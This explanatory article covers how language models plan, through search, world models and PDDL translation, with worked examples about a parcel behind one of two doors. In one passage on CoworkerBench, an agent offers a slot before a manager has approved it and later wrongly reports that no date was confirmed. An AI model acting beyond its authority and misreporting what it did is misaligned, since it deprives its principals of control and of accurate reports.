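# Can language models plan reliably in interactive environments when given explicit states and search?

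## States, actions and the parts of a planner

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called a planner, can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. For decades, planners were search algorithms working on problems that a human expert had written out in a formal notation. People can now also describe a problem in ordinary words to a language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting it, and ask for a plan. They can also connect the model to an interactive environment such as a website, a game or a simulated household, where it chooses an action, receives an observation and chooses again.

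Between 2022 and 2024, several groups found that language models failed even simple planning tasks. Researchers responded by adding structure outside the model, such as a separate planner or a search over candidate steps. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) sketches this history. More recently, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that the best model they tested solves more benchmark tasks without outside help than leading classical planners do. How much the added structure still helps therefore depends on the model.

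### The elements of a planning problem

A state is everything about the world at one moment that affects what actions will do next. A description of the state is complete enough if it has the Markov property, which means that knowing earlier states would not change a prediction made from the present state and the chosen action (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it changes. A transition is the step from one state to the next, and a goal is a condition that some states meet.

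*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a planning task, a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩ of states S, actions A, a transition function γ, an initial state s₀ and goal states G. The value γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and it is undefined when a does not apply in s. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if each action applies in the state produced by the earlier ones, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. Classical planners usually read such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In an example from Corrêa and colleagues, a "drive" action moves a truck between connected cities, and one plan is to load a package in Paris, drive to London and unload it there.

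### A parcel behind one of two doors

Take a smaller problem. An agent stands in a hall with two locked doors, and a parcel lies behind one of them. The agent has one key, which fits both locks but works only once. Each door carries a label naming what is behind it, in print too small to read from the hall. Five variables describe the state:

- position: hall, left door or right door
- key: fresh or spent
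- left door: locked or open
- right door: locked or open
- parcel: behind the left door, behind the right door or in the agent's hands

The agent can walk between the three positions, read the label of the door where it stands, unlock that door, and take the parcel if the door is open and the parcel is there. Unlocking a door opens it and uses up the key. The variables allow 72 combinations, of which 24 can arise under these rules. If the agent knew that the parcel was on the left, a valid plan would have three actions: walk to the left door, unlock it, and take the parcel.

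Unlocking a door is irreversible because the agent can't restore a spent key. This does no harm if the door is the correct one, but opening the wrong door leads to a dead end. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no course of action has any chance of reaching the goal. Six of the 24 states are dead ends. In all six, the key is spent and the wrong door is open, so the agent can't reach the goal from any position.

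Kolobov and colleagues also separate dead ends that a careful agent can avoid from those it cannot. In this example, the agent can avoid them by reading a label. If both labels were blank, no policy could do better than an even chance, and the agent's designer would have to decide how much a failure matters. Kolobov and colleagues compare a traveller who may miss a concert and lose the price of a ticket with climbers on Everest, whose only sensible first aim is to maximise their chance of coming back.

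The same trade-off appears with readable labels. Suppose that each action carries a penalty of 1, losing the parcel carries a penalty of D, and the parcel is equally likely to be behind either door. Guessing takes three actions when it succeeds and two when it fails, so its average penalty is 2.5 + D/2. Reading the left label first always succeeds, and takes four actions if the parcel is behind the left door and five if it is not, so its average penalty is 4.5. Reading therefore has the lower average penalty when D exceeds 4. An evaluation that counts only steps on successful runs would rank guessing higher.

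The problem is awkward because one of the five variables is hidden. The agent sees only part of the state and must infer the rest, which is called partial observability. Kaelbling and colleagues handle this with a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the world might be in. The agent revises it after every action and observation. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of one half to each door. Reading one label makes it certain, since there are only two doors and one parcel.

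Their example, the tiger problem, is the forerunner of this one. A tiger waits behind one door and a reward behind the other. Opening the correct door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. An agent with no idea where the tiger is would average −45 by opening a door, so with one move left it should listen. With two moves left it should listen first, whatever it believes, because opening a door moves the tiger at random, and what the agent has learned about its location is then no longer useful.

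A fixed list of actions is not a sensible plan for fetching the parcel, because the right third action depends on what the agent reads on the label. The agent needs a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation it may meet. In the two-door example, the agent walks to the left door and reads the label. If the label names the parcel, the agent unlocks that door and takes the parcel. Otherwise, it walks to the right door, unlocks it and takes the parcel from there. Under partial observability, the situation that determines each action has to be the agent's belief about the state, because the agent cannot observe the true state.

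### Planning in advance and planning while acting

*Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines open-loop planning as computing the whole sequence of actions from the initial state, and closed-loop planning as choosing each action based on the states seen so far. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but clarify that it depends on the history of exchanges with the environment. A model that repeatedly drafts, criticises and redrafts a plan is still planning in advance if it has received nothing new from the environment. They also distinguish actions that only inspect the world from actions that change it. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, many actions in practice do some of both, such as walking up to a door to read its label.

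An agent that acts in the environment can always do at least as well as one that plans in advance, provided it can look up everything the advance planner is told and has enough moves, because it can make a plan first and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this for their test environment but find that agents do worse when acting. GPT-4o, the best of their four models, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a full plan and 40% when it acted. Across all the models, the agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and most failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. All four were older models without training for long reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The proof does not depend on the model, so if a newer agent also does worse when acting in an environment of this kind,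 the cause is how the agent acts rather than the environment.

Replanning lies between the extremes. The agent makes a plan, follows it, and makes another when the world departs from it. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a crude planner of this kind. When actions have chance outcomes, it ignores the probabilities, plans as though nothing were uncertain, and plans again from its current state if something unexpected happens. It won the 2004 international competition for probabilistic planning, in which most entrants reasoned about the probabilities explicitly. It did best on problems where the agent could try again after a failed action. It failed most of its trials on several problems with dead ends, although on one of these, a world of exploding blocks, every other entrant failed altogether.

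The two-door example shows why. Such a planner might treat the contents of a room as a chance outcome of unlocking it. One version of FF-Replan turns every possible outcome into a separate action that the planner may choose, so it would choose the action in which unlocking the door reveals the parcel. Its shortest plan would therefore skip reading the label. Half the time, the parcel would not be in the room, and replanning could not help because the key would already be used up.

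### Four parts, and who fills them

A planner, which compares courses of action before committing to one, has four parts. The proposer suggests candidate actions. The world model predicts what each action would lead to. The evaluator scores the results. The search procedure determines which possibilities to explore further, when to stop, and which action to take. Either a language model or ordinary code can serve as any of these parts.

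| Part | In the two-door problem | As a language model | As ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | At the left door: read, unlock or walk away | Writes a few actions that seem sensible | Lists every action whose preconditions hold |
| World model | Unlocking leaves the door open and the key spent | Describes the expected result in words | Runs a function that updates the five variables |
| Evaluator | A spent key and the wrong door open: worthless | Rates how promising the situation looks | Tests for the goal or applies a scoring formula |
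| Search procedure | Compare reading first with unlocking at once | Weighs the alternatives in its own reasoning text | Runs a standard search algorithm |

Published systems divide the work of planning differently. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), an early and influential design, has a generator of next steps, an evaluator and a search algorithm, but no separate world model. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, restates the design in classical search terms and separates a goal test from the evaluator. In his account, an ordinary program stores the tree and chooses which branch to extend. It calls the language model only to propose or judge a step.

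His paper also uses the word "state" to mean the problem text plus all the steps written so far. He argues that this sequence implicitly fixes a configuration of the world, which is true when the steps are actions with known effects. But an agent that walks to the left door, then to the right door and back again is in the same state as one that walked to the left door and stayed. When each state is written as five variables, the values match and a program can discard the duplicate. When each state is written as a text history, the two texts differ in length, so the program would have to recover the configuration from each text to detect the duplicate.

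Planners that have a world model commonly use it in a cycle that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call propose, simulate, score. They distinguish models that predict the next state directly from models that write a program to predict it. The program gives the same answer each time, and people can inspect and test it, but someone must be able to write the environment's rules in code, which is hard to do for everyday common sense and the many rare behaviours of websites. A world model can also mix approaches. *GATS* (2026) arranges its world model in layers, from specific ones that need little compute to general ones that need more, and uses the language model only for transitions that the earlier layers cannot settle.

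Separating these parts matters because each can cause a different kind of failure. If the proposer never suggests reading the label, the search cannot find the best policy, however long it runs. If the world model wrongly predicts that the key will work twice, a reckless plan will look safe. An evaluator that rewards opening any door will favour guessing, and a search that looks only one step ahead will undervalue reading the label, because doing so does not immediately bring the parcel any nearer. Reporting only whether search helped therefore does not show which part was responsible.

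The usual alternative has none of these parts as separate components. In ReAct, a widely used design that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues take as their baseline, a single model reads the full history of the episode, writes a line of reasoning and issues one action, repeating this after each observation. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes this direct route from observations to action as the dominant pattern among language agents. At the two doors, such an agent may well read the label first, but its reason for doing so would be in the text it wrote, and no outside record would stop it from acting as though the key were still fresh.

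A plain agent can also plan. In its reasoning text, it can list options, predict the outcome of each and reject the bad ones. This is called self-simulation when the same model chooses the action and predicts the outcomes, and a model with long training in reasoning may do much of it unprompted. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues excluded such models from their study because the models already do internally part of what the added machinery does externally. For a recent model, the relevant comparison is between lookahead inside its text and lookahead that a separate program controls.

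### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate, and it treats consistency across repeated runs as a property to measure separately. Suppose two careless agents have to fetch a parcel from each of many buildings with the same two-door layout. One always unlocks the left door and the other picks a door at random, so each succeeds about half the time. If both visit every building three times, with the key and doors restored between visits, the first agent succeeds on all three visits in about half of the buildings and on none in the rest. The second succeeds at least once in about seven out of eight buildings, but all three times in only about one out of eight. One common measure of consistency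 is pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed.

The difference between solving a task once and solving it every time is large even for current systems. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a working day, on tasks that were hard mostly because the agents had to judge which decisions were theirs to make. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run and 84.0% at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% all three times. In one task it played a television programming director who had to move an advertiser's show. It passed every check in one run. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, and in one of those it later wrote that no date was confirmed, when the advertiser already had the offer.

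## Tree search over actions a model proposes

A tree search compares where different actions lead, whereas an agent that takes one action at a time never finds out where its other options would have led. The root of the tree is the current situation, each action the proposer suggests is a branch, and each branch ends in a node that represents the resulting situation. The search then picks a node and branches again from there. Most work with language models uses one of two families of algorithm, which differ in how they pick the node. Best-first search uses the evaluator's score for each node, while Monte Carlo tree search uses the average result of many trial runs.

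### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps a list, the frontier, of nodes it has reached but not yet extended. In each cycle, it takes the highest-scoring node off the frontier, gets actions for that node from the proposer, determines what each action leads to, scores the results and adds them to the frontier. It stops when a node scores high enough to count as the goal or when its budget runs out.

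Suppose that the parcel is behind the right door, that the agent does not know this, and that the search can try actions in the building and put everything back afterwards. With illustrative scores from 0 to 1, it might run like this:

| Cycle | Node taken from the frontier | Actions tried, with the score of each result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | Walk to the left door: 0.4. Walk to the right door: 0.4 |
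| 2 | Left door | Unlock it: 0 (wrong room, key spent). Read the label: 0.6 (the parcel must be on the right) |
| 3 | Left door, label read | Walk to the right door: 0.8. Unlock the left door: 0 |
| 4 | Right door, parcel known to be there | Unlock it: 0.9. Read its label: 0.8 |
| 5 | Right door, open | Take the parcel: 1 |

The search returns a five-action plan, but a three-action plan exists. The frontier still holds the right door from cycle 1, and unlocking it and taking the parcel would have finished the job. Best-first search follows the scores and does not guarantee the shortest plan. The classical A* algorithm instead ranks each node n by f(n) = g(n) + h(n), the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds a cheapest plan. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys several systems that build g and h from a language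 model's signals, but these estimates may be too high, so the search may miss the cheapest plan.

In cycle 2 the search used the only key on the wrong door and could continue only because it could restore the key. It could even have found the parcel by opening both doors in turn. A search that can undo its actions therefore has an easier problem than an agent with a single attempt, so a fair comparison would give the agent several attempts.

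*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies best-first search to working copies of websites, with one change to reduce how often the program must undo actions. The program adds each new page to the frontier with the previous page's score, and computes the new page's own score only when it takes that page off the frontier.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A single score can mislead, especially when an action has more than one possible result. Monte Carlo tree search, which many people know from the Go program AlphaGo, runs trial episodes instead. For every node it records the number of visits and the average return, meaning the average reward of the episodes that passed through it. Each iteration has four phases:

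1. Selection: starting at the root, move to the most promising child, then to that node's most promising child, until reaching a node without children.
2. Expansion: ask the proposer for actions at that node and add a child for each.
3. Simulation: play on from a new child to the end of the episode or to a depth limit.
4. Backpropagation: update the visit count and average return of every node on the path.

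The selection phase usually follows a rule known as UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

UCT(child) = average return of the child + c × √(ln N(parent) / N(child))

N is the number of visits. The average favours children that have done well so far. The square root favours children that the search has rarely tried, and it grows slowly with visits to the parent, so the search eventually returns to a child it has passed over. The constant c sets the balance between the two. *GATS* gives untried actions an infinite value, so the search tries every available action at least once.

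Suppose the agent is at the left door and can either unlock it at once (A) or read the label first (B). Because the parcel's location is unknown, each trial episode starts by picking a location at random. The return is 1 minus 0.05 for each action from this point on if the episode ends with the parcel, and 0 if the agent opens the wrong door.

The search has tried A six times. In four of those trials the draw happened to put the parcel on the left, and unlocking and taking it returned 0.9. The other two returned 0, so the average is 0.6. It has tried B three times. One trial reached the parcel in three actions, for 0.85. Another wandered about and needed seven, for 0.65. The last ignored the label and opened the wrong door, so the average is 0.5. With nine visits to the parent and c = 1:

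- A: 0.6 + √(ln 9 / 6) ≈ 0.6 + 0.61 ≈ 1.21
- B: 0.5 + √(ln 9 / 3) ≈ 0.5 + 0.86 ≈ 1.36

The search explores B, although B has the lower average. With c below about 0.4, it would have returned to A. If the new trial follows the label and returns 0.8, B's average rises to (3 × 0.5 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.575, and the search selects B again. As the tree below B fills in, more trials follow the label, and B's average rises towards 0.825. A's average falls towards 0.45 as the lucky draws average out.

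Some systems pass the best return up the tree instead of the average. Wei and colleagues recommend this for tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and recommend averages where results vary a lot, as they do in the two-door problem. There, the best trial of unlocking at once returned 0.9 and the best possible trial of reading first returns 0.85, so a search that kept only the maximum would choose to guess by unlocking at once.

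Wei and colleagues also compare the two families. Best-first methods work well when time is short and the scores are reliable, but Monte Carlo tree search works better when success is apparent only at the end or when early signs are misleading.

### From reasoning steps to real feedback

*Tree of Thoughts* searches over pieces of reasoning, so it can abandon a branch without having to undo anything outside the model. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 proposed equations that each combined two of the remaining numbers, then judged three times whether reaching 24 was still "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program searched breadth-first, keeping only the five best partial solutions at each of three steps.

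The method solved 74% of 100 hard games. GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its steps in a single pass. When GPT-4 wrote 100 chains for each game, and a game counted as solved if any chain was right, it solved 49%. Extra attempts alone can therefore produce much of the improvement over 4%, but the search still did better.

The choice of model mattered as much as the search algorithm. With GPT-3.5 as both proposer and evaluator, the same search solved 19% of games. It solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 evaluated, but 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 evaluated, so a stronger proposer helped more than a stronger evaluator in this game. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 86% with a single chain of reasoning and 90% with a simple version of the search.

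In the same paper's crossword test, the program used depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before trying another. It dropped any branch in which GPT-4 judged a remaining clue impossible to fill. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct answers because the words were obscure. Without this pruning, the search did worse overall, but it reached the correct grid in three games that the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps.

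Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, added an explicit prediction of the next state. Their system, RAP, uses different prompts to have one language model both propose actions and predict their effects. Monte Carlo tree search then runs entirely over predicted states. They tested RAP on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which an agent restacks blocks, using at most five blocks. For each move, the model predicted which facts about the blocks would change, and the program updated its record of the state accordingly.

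With 20 iterations of RAP's search, the open-weight model LLaMA-33B solved 64% of 201 problems that needed two, four or six moves. With chain-of-thought prompting instead, it solved 17% of the two-move problems, 2% of the four-move problems and none of the six-move ones. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 48% of the same mix of problems with chain-of-thought prompting. RAP's lead over GPT-4 came from the shorter problems. On the six-move problems, RAP solved 42% and GPT-4 solved 40%.

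Unlike the chain-of-thought runs, RAP used a program that offered the search only moves the rules allowed and rewarded predicted states for each goal condition they met. The result therefore supports the method as a whole, but does not show how much the predictions contributed. Hao and colleagues also ran the larger Llama 2 70B on the full set of 602 problems. In the harder of two settings, RAP solved 51% and chain-of-thought prompting 5%, but RAP's rate fell to 9% on problems that needed twelve moves.

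*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) returned to using real results from the environment. Its system, LATS, carries out each proposed action and reads the observation before the model scores it. The final score combines the model's rating with a measure of how often the model proposes the same action when asked repeatedly. After a failed episode, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to later prompts.

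One test of LATS used WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products where the agent must buy an item that fits a description. Compared with ReAct, LATS raised GPT-3.5's average score, which measures how many of the requested attributes the purchase has, from 53.8 to 75.9. The share of fully correct purchases rose from 28% to 38%. When ReAct also got 30 attempts and kept its best, it reached 32%. The test used 50 instructions, so that last difference was 19 correct purchases against 16, which is too small to be strong evidence. The gap in average score was wider, at 75.9 against 59.1.

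LATS has to be able to return to earlier states, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. Each WebShop episode ends with a purchase that the environment grades, and a search can make dozens of trial purchases only because the store is simulated. The feedback can also be more informative than an agent would get in practice. In their test on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, the environment told the agent whether each answer was correct, which a user could do only by already knowing the answer. With this feedback, LATS reached 63% accuracy, compared with 32% for ReAct.

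### One imagined step

A search on a live website cannot undo some actions, such as placing an order. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed WebDreamer to predict the effects of actions before taking them. At each step, GPT-4o proposes several actions, drops those that seem irrelevant, and writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the page. The model then rates whether the predicted result completes the task (1), is on track (0.5) or is wrong (0), and the program averages several such ratings. The agent carries out the action with the highest average and repeats the process from the real page that results.

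On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, GPT-4o completed 26.0% when it acted directly and 37.0% with WebDreamer. The size of the gain is uncertain because the difference is 11 tasks and the results were scored by an automatic judge that agrees with people 85% of the time. Gu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on 3.1 million recorded page changes. The agent completed 35.0% of the tasks when this model supplied the predictions.

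These figures come from looking one action ahead. Looking two or three actions ahead still beat acting directly, but by less. On an imagined page, the model tended to propose a next action that sounded helpful, whether or not the page offered it. As a result, the imagined futures all looked plausible, and the scorer could no longer distinguish between them.

Researchers disagree about why the single step helped. Most of the gain on shopping tasks in the VisualWebArena benchmark disappeared when Gu and colleagues removed the imagined outcomes and had the scorer rank the actions alone. But Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, used placebo texts in a simulated household to argue that descriptions of imagined outcomes mostly repeat what the model already knows.

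In the two-door problem, the model cannot know what is behind the left door, so its imagined outcomes for unlocking it should show the parcel half the time and the wrong room the other half. If the parcel is rated 0.5 and the wrong room 0, unlocking scores 0.25 on average. Reading the label keeps the agent on track whatever the label says, so reading scores 0.5 and the agent chooses it. If the model instead imagines the parcel every time, unlocking also scores 0.5, and the agent may choose to unlock the door and lose the parcel.

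### Where the next state comes from

These systems differ most in how they determine the result of an action. They can take the action in the real environment and then undo it, take it in an exact copy of the environment, or predict its result.

Undoing an action takes almost no work when the whole state is text, because the program only has to delete the latest lines. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, contrast this with coding agents, whose commands delete files and install packages. Editing the agent's history does not reverse these changes. If nobody has saved the earlier state, the program must start over and repeat every action up to the chosen point, which takes longer for deeper nodes. In their measurements on code repair, one such return took 14.2 seconds.

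Koh and colleagues used the same reset-and-repeat method on their websites. Gu and colleagues timed it on a classified-advertisements site in VisualWebArena, with GPT-4o in every role. An agent acting directly took 68 seconds per task, WebDreamer 184 and the tree search 749. The tree search was somewhat more accurate, solving 26.2% of tasks across the benchmark's three sites, against 23.6% for WebDreamer and 17.6% for the direct agent. This method usually can't be used on live sites, because nobody can reset a shop's database for the agent. Later designs such as *WebOperator* (2025) made safe backtracking central to the search.

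The search can make mistakes in a copy of the environment without consequences, as long as the copy is complete. For a coding agent, the copy must include both the files on disk and the memory of running programs. If the search restores only the files, a running program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. Of the existing systems that Dong and colleagues measured, one took about 0.8 seconds to save such a state and 0.6 seconds to restore it, and another took about 1.1 and 0.4 seconds. Across the systems they compared, saving and restoring took 39–51% of total search time.

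Their own system saves only what has changed since the last copy. An average step changes about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files, so this cut a restore to about 2 milliseconds and its share of search time to 1–2%. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software agents, simplifies the problem by forbidding background processes. Everything that lasts from one turn to the next is then on disk, so a copy of the disk and the agent's text is enough to branch from any turn. Neither approach can undo a command's effects outside the machine, such as sending an email.

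Predicting the next state leaves the environment unchanged, but it requires a model call and may be wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish models that write out the full next state from models that write only the change. Full descriptions suit compact worlds such as text games. Web pages can run to thousands of words, and a click alters only a few elements, so many systems for web pages, such as WebDreamer, predict only the change. If someone has written the environment's rules as a program, the search can run that program to get the next state without calling a model.

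### Counting model calls

Suppose that every node has b branches and the tree is d levels deep. The search must ask for proposals at 1 + b + … + b^(d−1) nodes, a sum that can be written P. Each of these nodes has b children, so there are bP new states to obtain and bP to score. If one call proposes all the branches at a node, and a model also predicts and scores each state in one call apiece, the total is P(1 + 2b). If the environment, a copy or a program supplies the next states, it is P(1 + b). With three branches per node:

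| Depth | New states | Calls if a model predicts them | Calls if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 28 | 16 |
| 3 | 39 | 91 | 52 |
| 5 | 363 | 847 | 484 |

The first row is close to WebDreamer, which uses an extra call to drop weak candidates and may sample each prediction and rating more than once. An agent that runs a new search before every action makes the number of calls shown in the table each time.

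No practical system builds the full tree at these depths. *Tree of Thoughts* kept at most five nodes per level, so the number of calls grew in proportion to depth, and a Game of 24 needed at most 11 rounds of proposals. The search still cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for the 100 separate chains. Koh and colleagues allowed five branches per state and a depth of five. A full tree would contain 3,905 new states, but they stopped after scoring 20. Their program sampled 20 outputs for each set of proposals, so a single search could still use nearly 400 outputs for proposals alone.

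Merging repeated states saves more. *GATS* stores its search as a graph, so two routes to the same state share one node, with the same predictions and visit counts. In the two-door example, a node has to record the agent's belief as well as where objects are. If opening a door shows what is behind it, there are 27 possible nodes: 24 in which the agent knows where the parcel is, and one for each of its three positions in which it does not yet know. A tree with three branches per node has more than 27 nodes by depth three.

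*GATS* also reports measured counts of model calls, using the small model Llama 3.2 on 100 artificial tasks with dead ends and misleading paths. ReAct made 13 calls per task and solved 64%. LATS solved 70.7% with 17 calls per task on a small search budget, and 92.0% with 37 calls on a larger one. GATS solved every task without any calls during planning, but its program already had the exact preconditions and effects of every action, so it didn't need to call a model. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing the rules more than the value of a particular search algorithm.

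Calls also differ in length and in the size of the model they use. Wei and colleagues suggest estimating the computation for the proposer and for the evaluator as 2 × parameters × tokens (the word fragments a model processes), adding the computation for any outside checks, and reporting elapsed time separately. By this measure, a search with a large proposer and a small evaluator can use much less computation than one would expect from its number of calls.

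A wide tree may also contain fewer distinct actions than branches. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) observe in *SYMPHONY* that repeated requests to one model tend to produce nearly the same action. At the left door, five proposals that all amount to unlocking it would use five predictions and five scores on a single option. SYMPHONY divides the proposals among several models, using a rule much like UCT to choose which model to ask next. Zhu and colleagues found that this gave more distinct branches per node.

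## States written as formulas, graphs and programs

GATS could search without calling a model because its program already contained the preconditions and effects of every action. Few tasks come with these already written. People describe tasks in words, or an agent learns about them by acting, and a person or a language model must then write a state that a program can update and compare. The main forms are facts with rules for changing them, variables with a function that updates them, and graphs of the situations an agent has visited. All three allow ordinary search, but each can misrepresent the world differently.

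### Facts and rules in PDDL

PDDL divides a problem into two files. The domain file contains what stays the same from task to task: the kinds of fact that can be true, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. If the parcel is behind the right door, the core of the two files might look like this:

```
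(:action walk
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (agent-at ?from)
  :effect (and (not (agent-at ?from)) (agent-at ?to)))

(:action unlock
  :parameters (?d - door)
  :precondition (and (agent-at ?d) (locked ?d) (key-fresh))
  :effect (and (not (locked ?d)) (not (key-fresh)) (open ?d)))

(:action take
  :parameters (?d - door)
  :precondition (and (agent-at ?d) (open ?d) (parcel-behind ?d))
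  :effect (and (not (parcel-behind ?d)) (parcel-held)))

(:objects hall - place  left right - door)
(:init (agent-at hall) (key-fresh) (locked left) (locked right)
       (parcel-behind right))
(:goal (parcel-held))
```

A name with a question mark stands for any object of the given type, and a door counts as a place. A state s is the set of facts that are true, and every fact outside the set is false. An action a applies if all its preconditions are in s. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, write the state that follows as:

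T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The program removes the facts that the action makes false, then adds the facts that the action makes true. Unlocking the right door removes "locked right" and "key-fresh" and adds "open right". No action adds "key-fresh", so the key is permanently lost.

These files include no action for reading a label, which changes what the agent knows but nothing in the building. A classical planner assumes that the initial facts are complete and correct, so the agent has to find out where the parcel is before anyone can write the problem file.

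### The same problem as a program

The state can also be a set of program variables. Here, a few lines of Python take the place of the action rules:

```python
def successors(s):
    result = []
    for place in ("hall", "left", "right"):
        if place != s["position"]:
            result.append(("walk to " + place, {**s, "position": place}))
    door = s["position"]
    if door != "hall":
        if s[door] == "locked" and s["key"] == "fresh":
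            result.append(("unlock " + door, {**s, door: "open", "key": "spent"}))
        if s[door] == "open" and s["parcel"] == door:
            result.append(("take parcel", {**s, "parcel": "held"}))
    return result

def is_goal(s):
    return s["parcel"] == "held"
```

The first function lists each action that is possible in state s, together with a copy of the state that includes the action's changes. The second tests for the goal. Breadth-first search needs nothing else. It examines states in the order in which it found them, so it finishes with the states one action away before it starts on those two actions away, and it discards any state it has already found. With the parcel behind the right door, it runs like this:

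| Step | State examined | New states | Repeats discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: in the hall, both doors locked | B: at the left door. C: at the right door | None |
| 2 | B | D: left door open, key spent | A, C |
| 3 | C | E: right door open, key spent | A, B |
| 4 | D | F: as D, but in the hall. G: as D, but at the right door | None |
| 5 | E | H: as E, but in the hall. I: as E, but at the left door. J: parcel in hand | None |

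State J meets the goal, and the route to it is to walk to the right door, unlock it and take the parcel. Breadth-first search always finds a plan with the fewest actions if the functions are correct. Here it found 10 of the 12 states that can arise when the parcel starts on the right, including three dead ends (D, F and G).

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, proposed that a language model should write these two functions once and then take no part in the search. The method is now known as Thought of Search. They tested it on the Game of 24, a puzzle also used to test Tree of Thoughts. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote the successor function five times, needing an average of two exchanges with a user. With each version, breadth-first search solved all 1,361 solvable games in a set of 1,362 and correctly found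 that the other had no solution. Searching the whole set took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4.

The model's first goal test was wrong because it checked only whether the first number in the list was 24. From 4, 6, 1 and 1, a player can multiply 4 by 6 and add the two ones, which leaves the list 24, 2. The test would accept this list despite the leftover 2, so even an otherwise exact search using this test would return wrong answers. The model corrected the function after the user asked how many numbers a finished game should have. Cao, Katz and colleagues point out in *Automating Thought of Search* that the original method depends on a person for this kind of help.

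The Game of 24 also suits this method unusually well. Its rules fit in a short function, and a game has at most 4,573 states, so the search doesn't have to estimate which states are promising.

### Translating a description into PDDL

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the language model a narrower role. A human expert writes the domain file, and GPT-4 writes the problem file from a description of the task and one worked example. The classical planner Fast Downward then finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into ordinary language.

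LLM+P produced correct plans for 97 of 140 tasks, which were split evenly across seven domains. GPT-4 solved 24 when it was given a worked example and wrote the plans itself. A version of Tree of Thoughts solved only 5, mostly because it ran out of time. LLM+P solved every task about mixing cocktails but none about robots painting floor tiles. Without a worked example, LLM+P solved no tasks.

Most of its failures came from mistakes in the problem file. In the floor-tile tasks, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so no plan existed. An error like this is easy to notice because the planner reports that it cannot find a plan, as it would if the file for the two doors omitted "key-fresh". But if that file puts the parcel behind the left door, the planner returns a valid plan for the wrong problem, and the agent uses its key on the wrong room.

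Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, counted both kinds of error with a more recent model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. Their task was harder because the model had to write the domain file too, from descriptions that left out preconditions and effects. Their own system, PDDLCoder, lets the model decide when to check its notation, run the planner or ask a critic, which is another call to a language model, whether the resulting plan makes sense. They compared it with an earlier translation system, NL2Plan, and with a model that simply reasons and writes a plan. These are the results on 106 problems:

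| Method | Invalid notation | No plan found | Plan fails when carried out | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| Plan written directly | – | – | 27 | 79 |
| PDDLCoder without the critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

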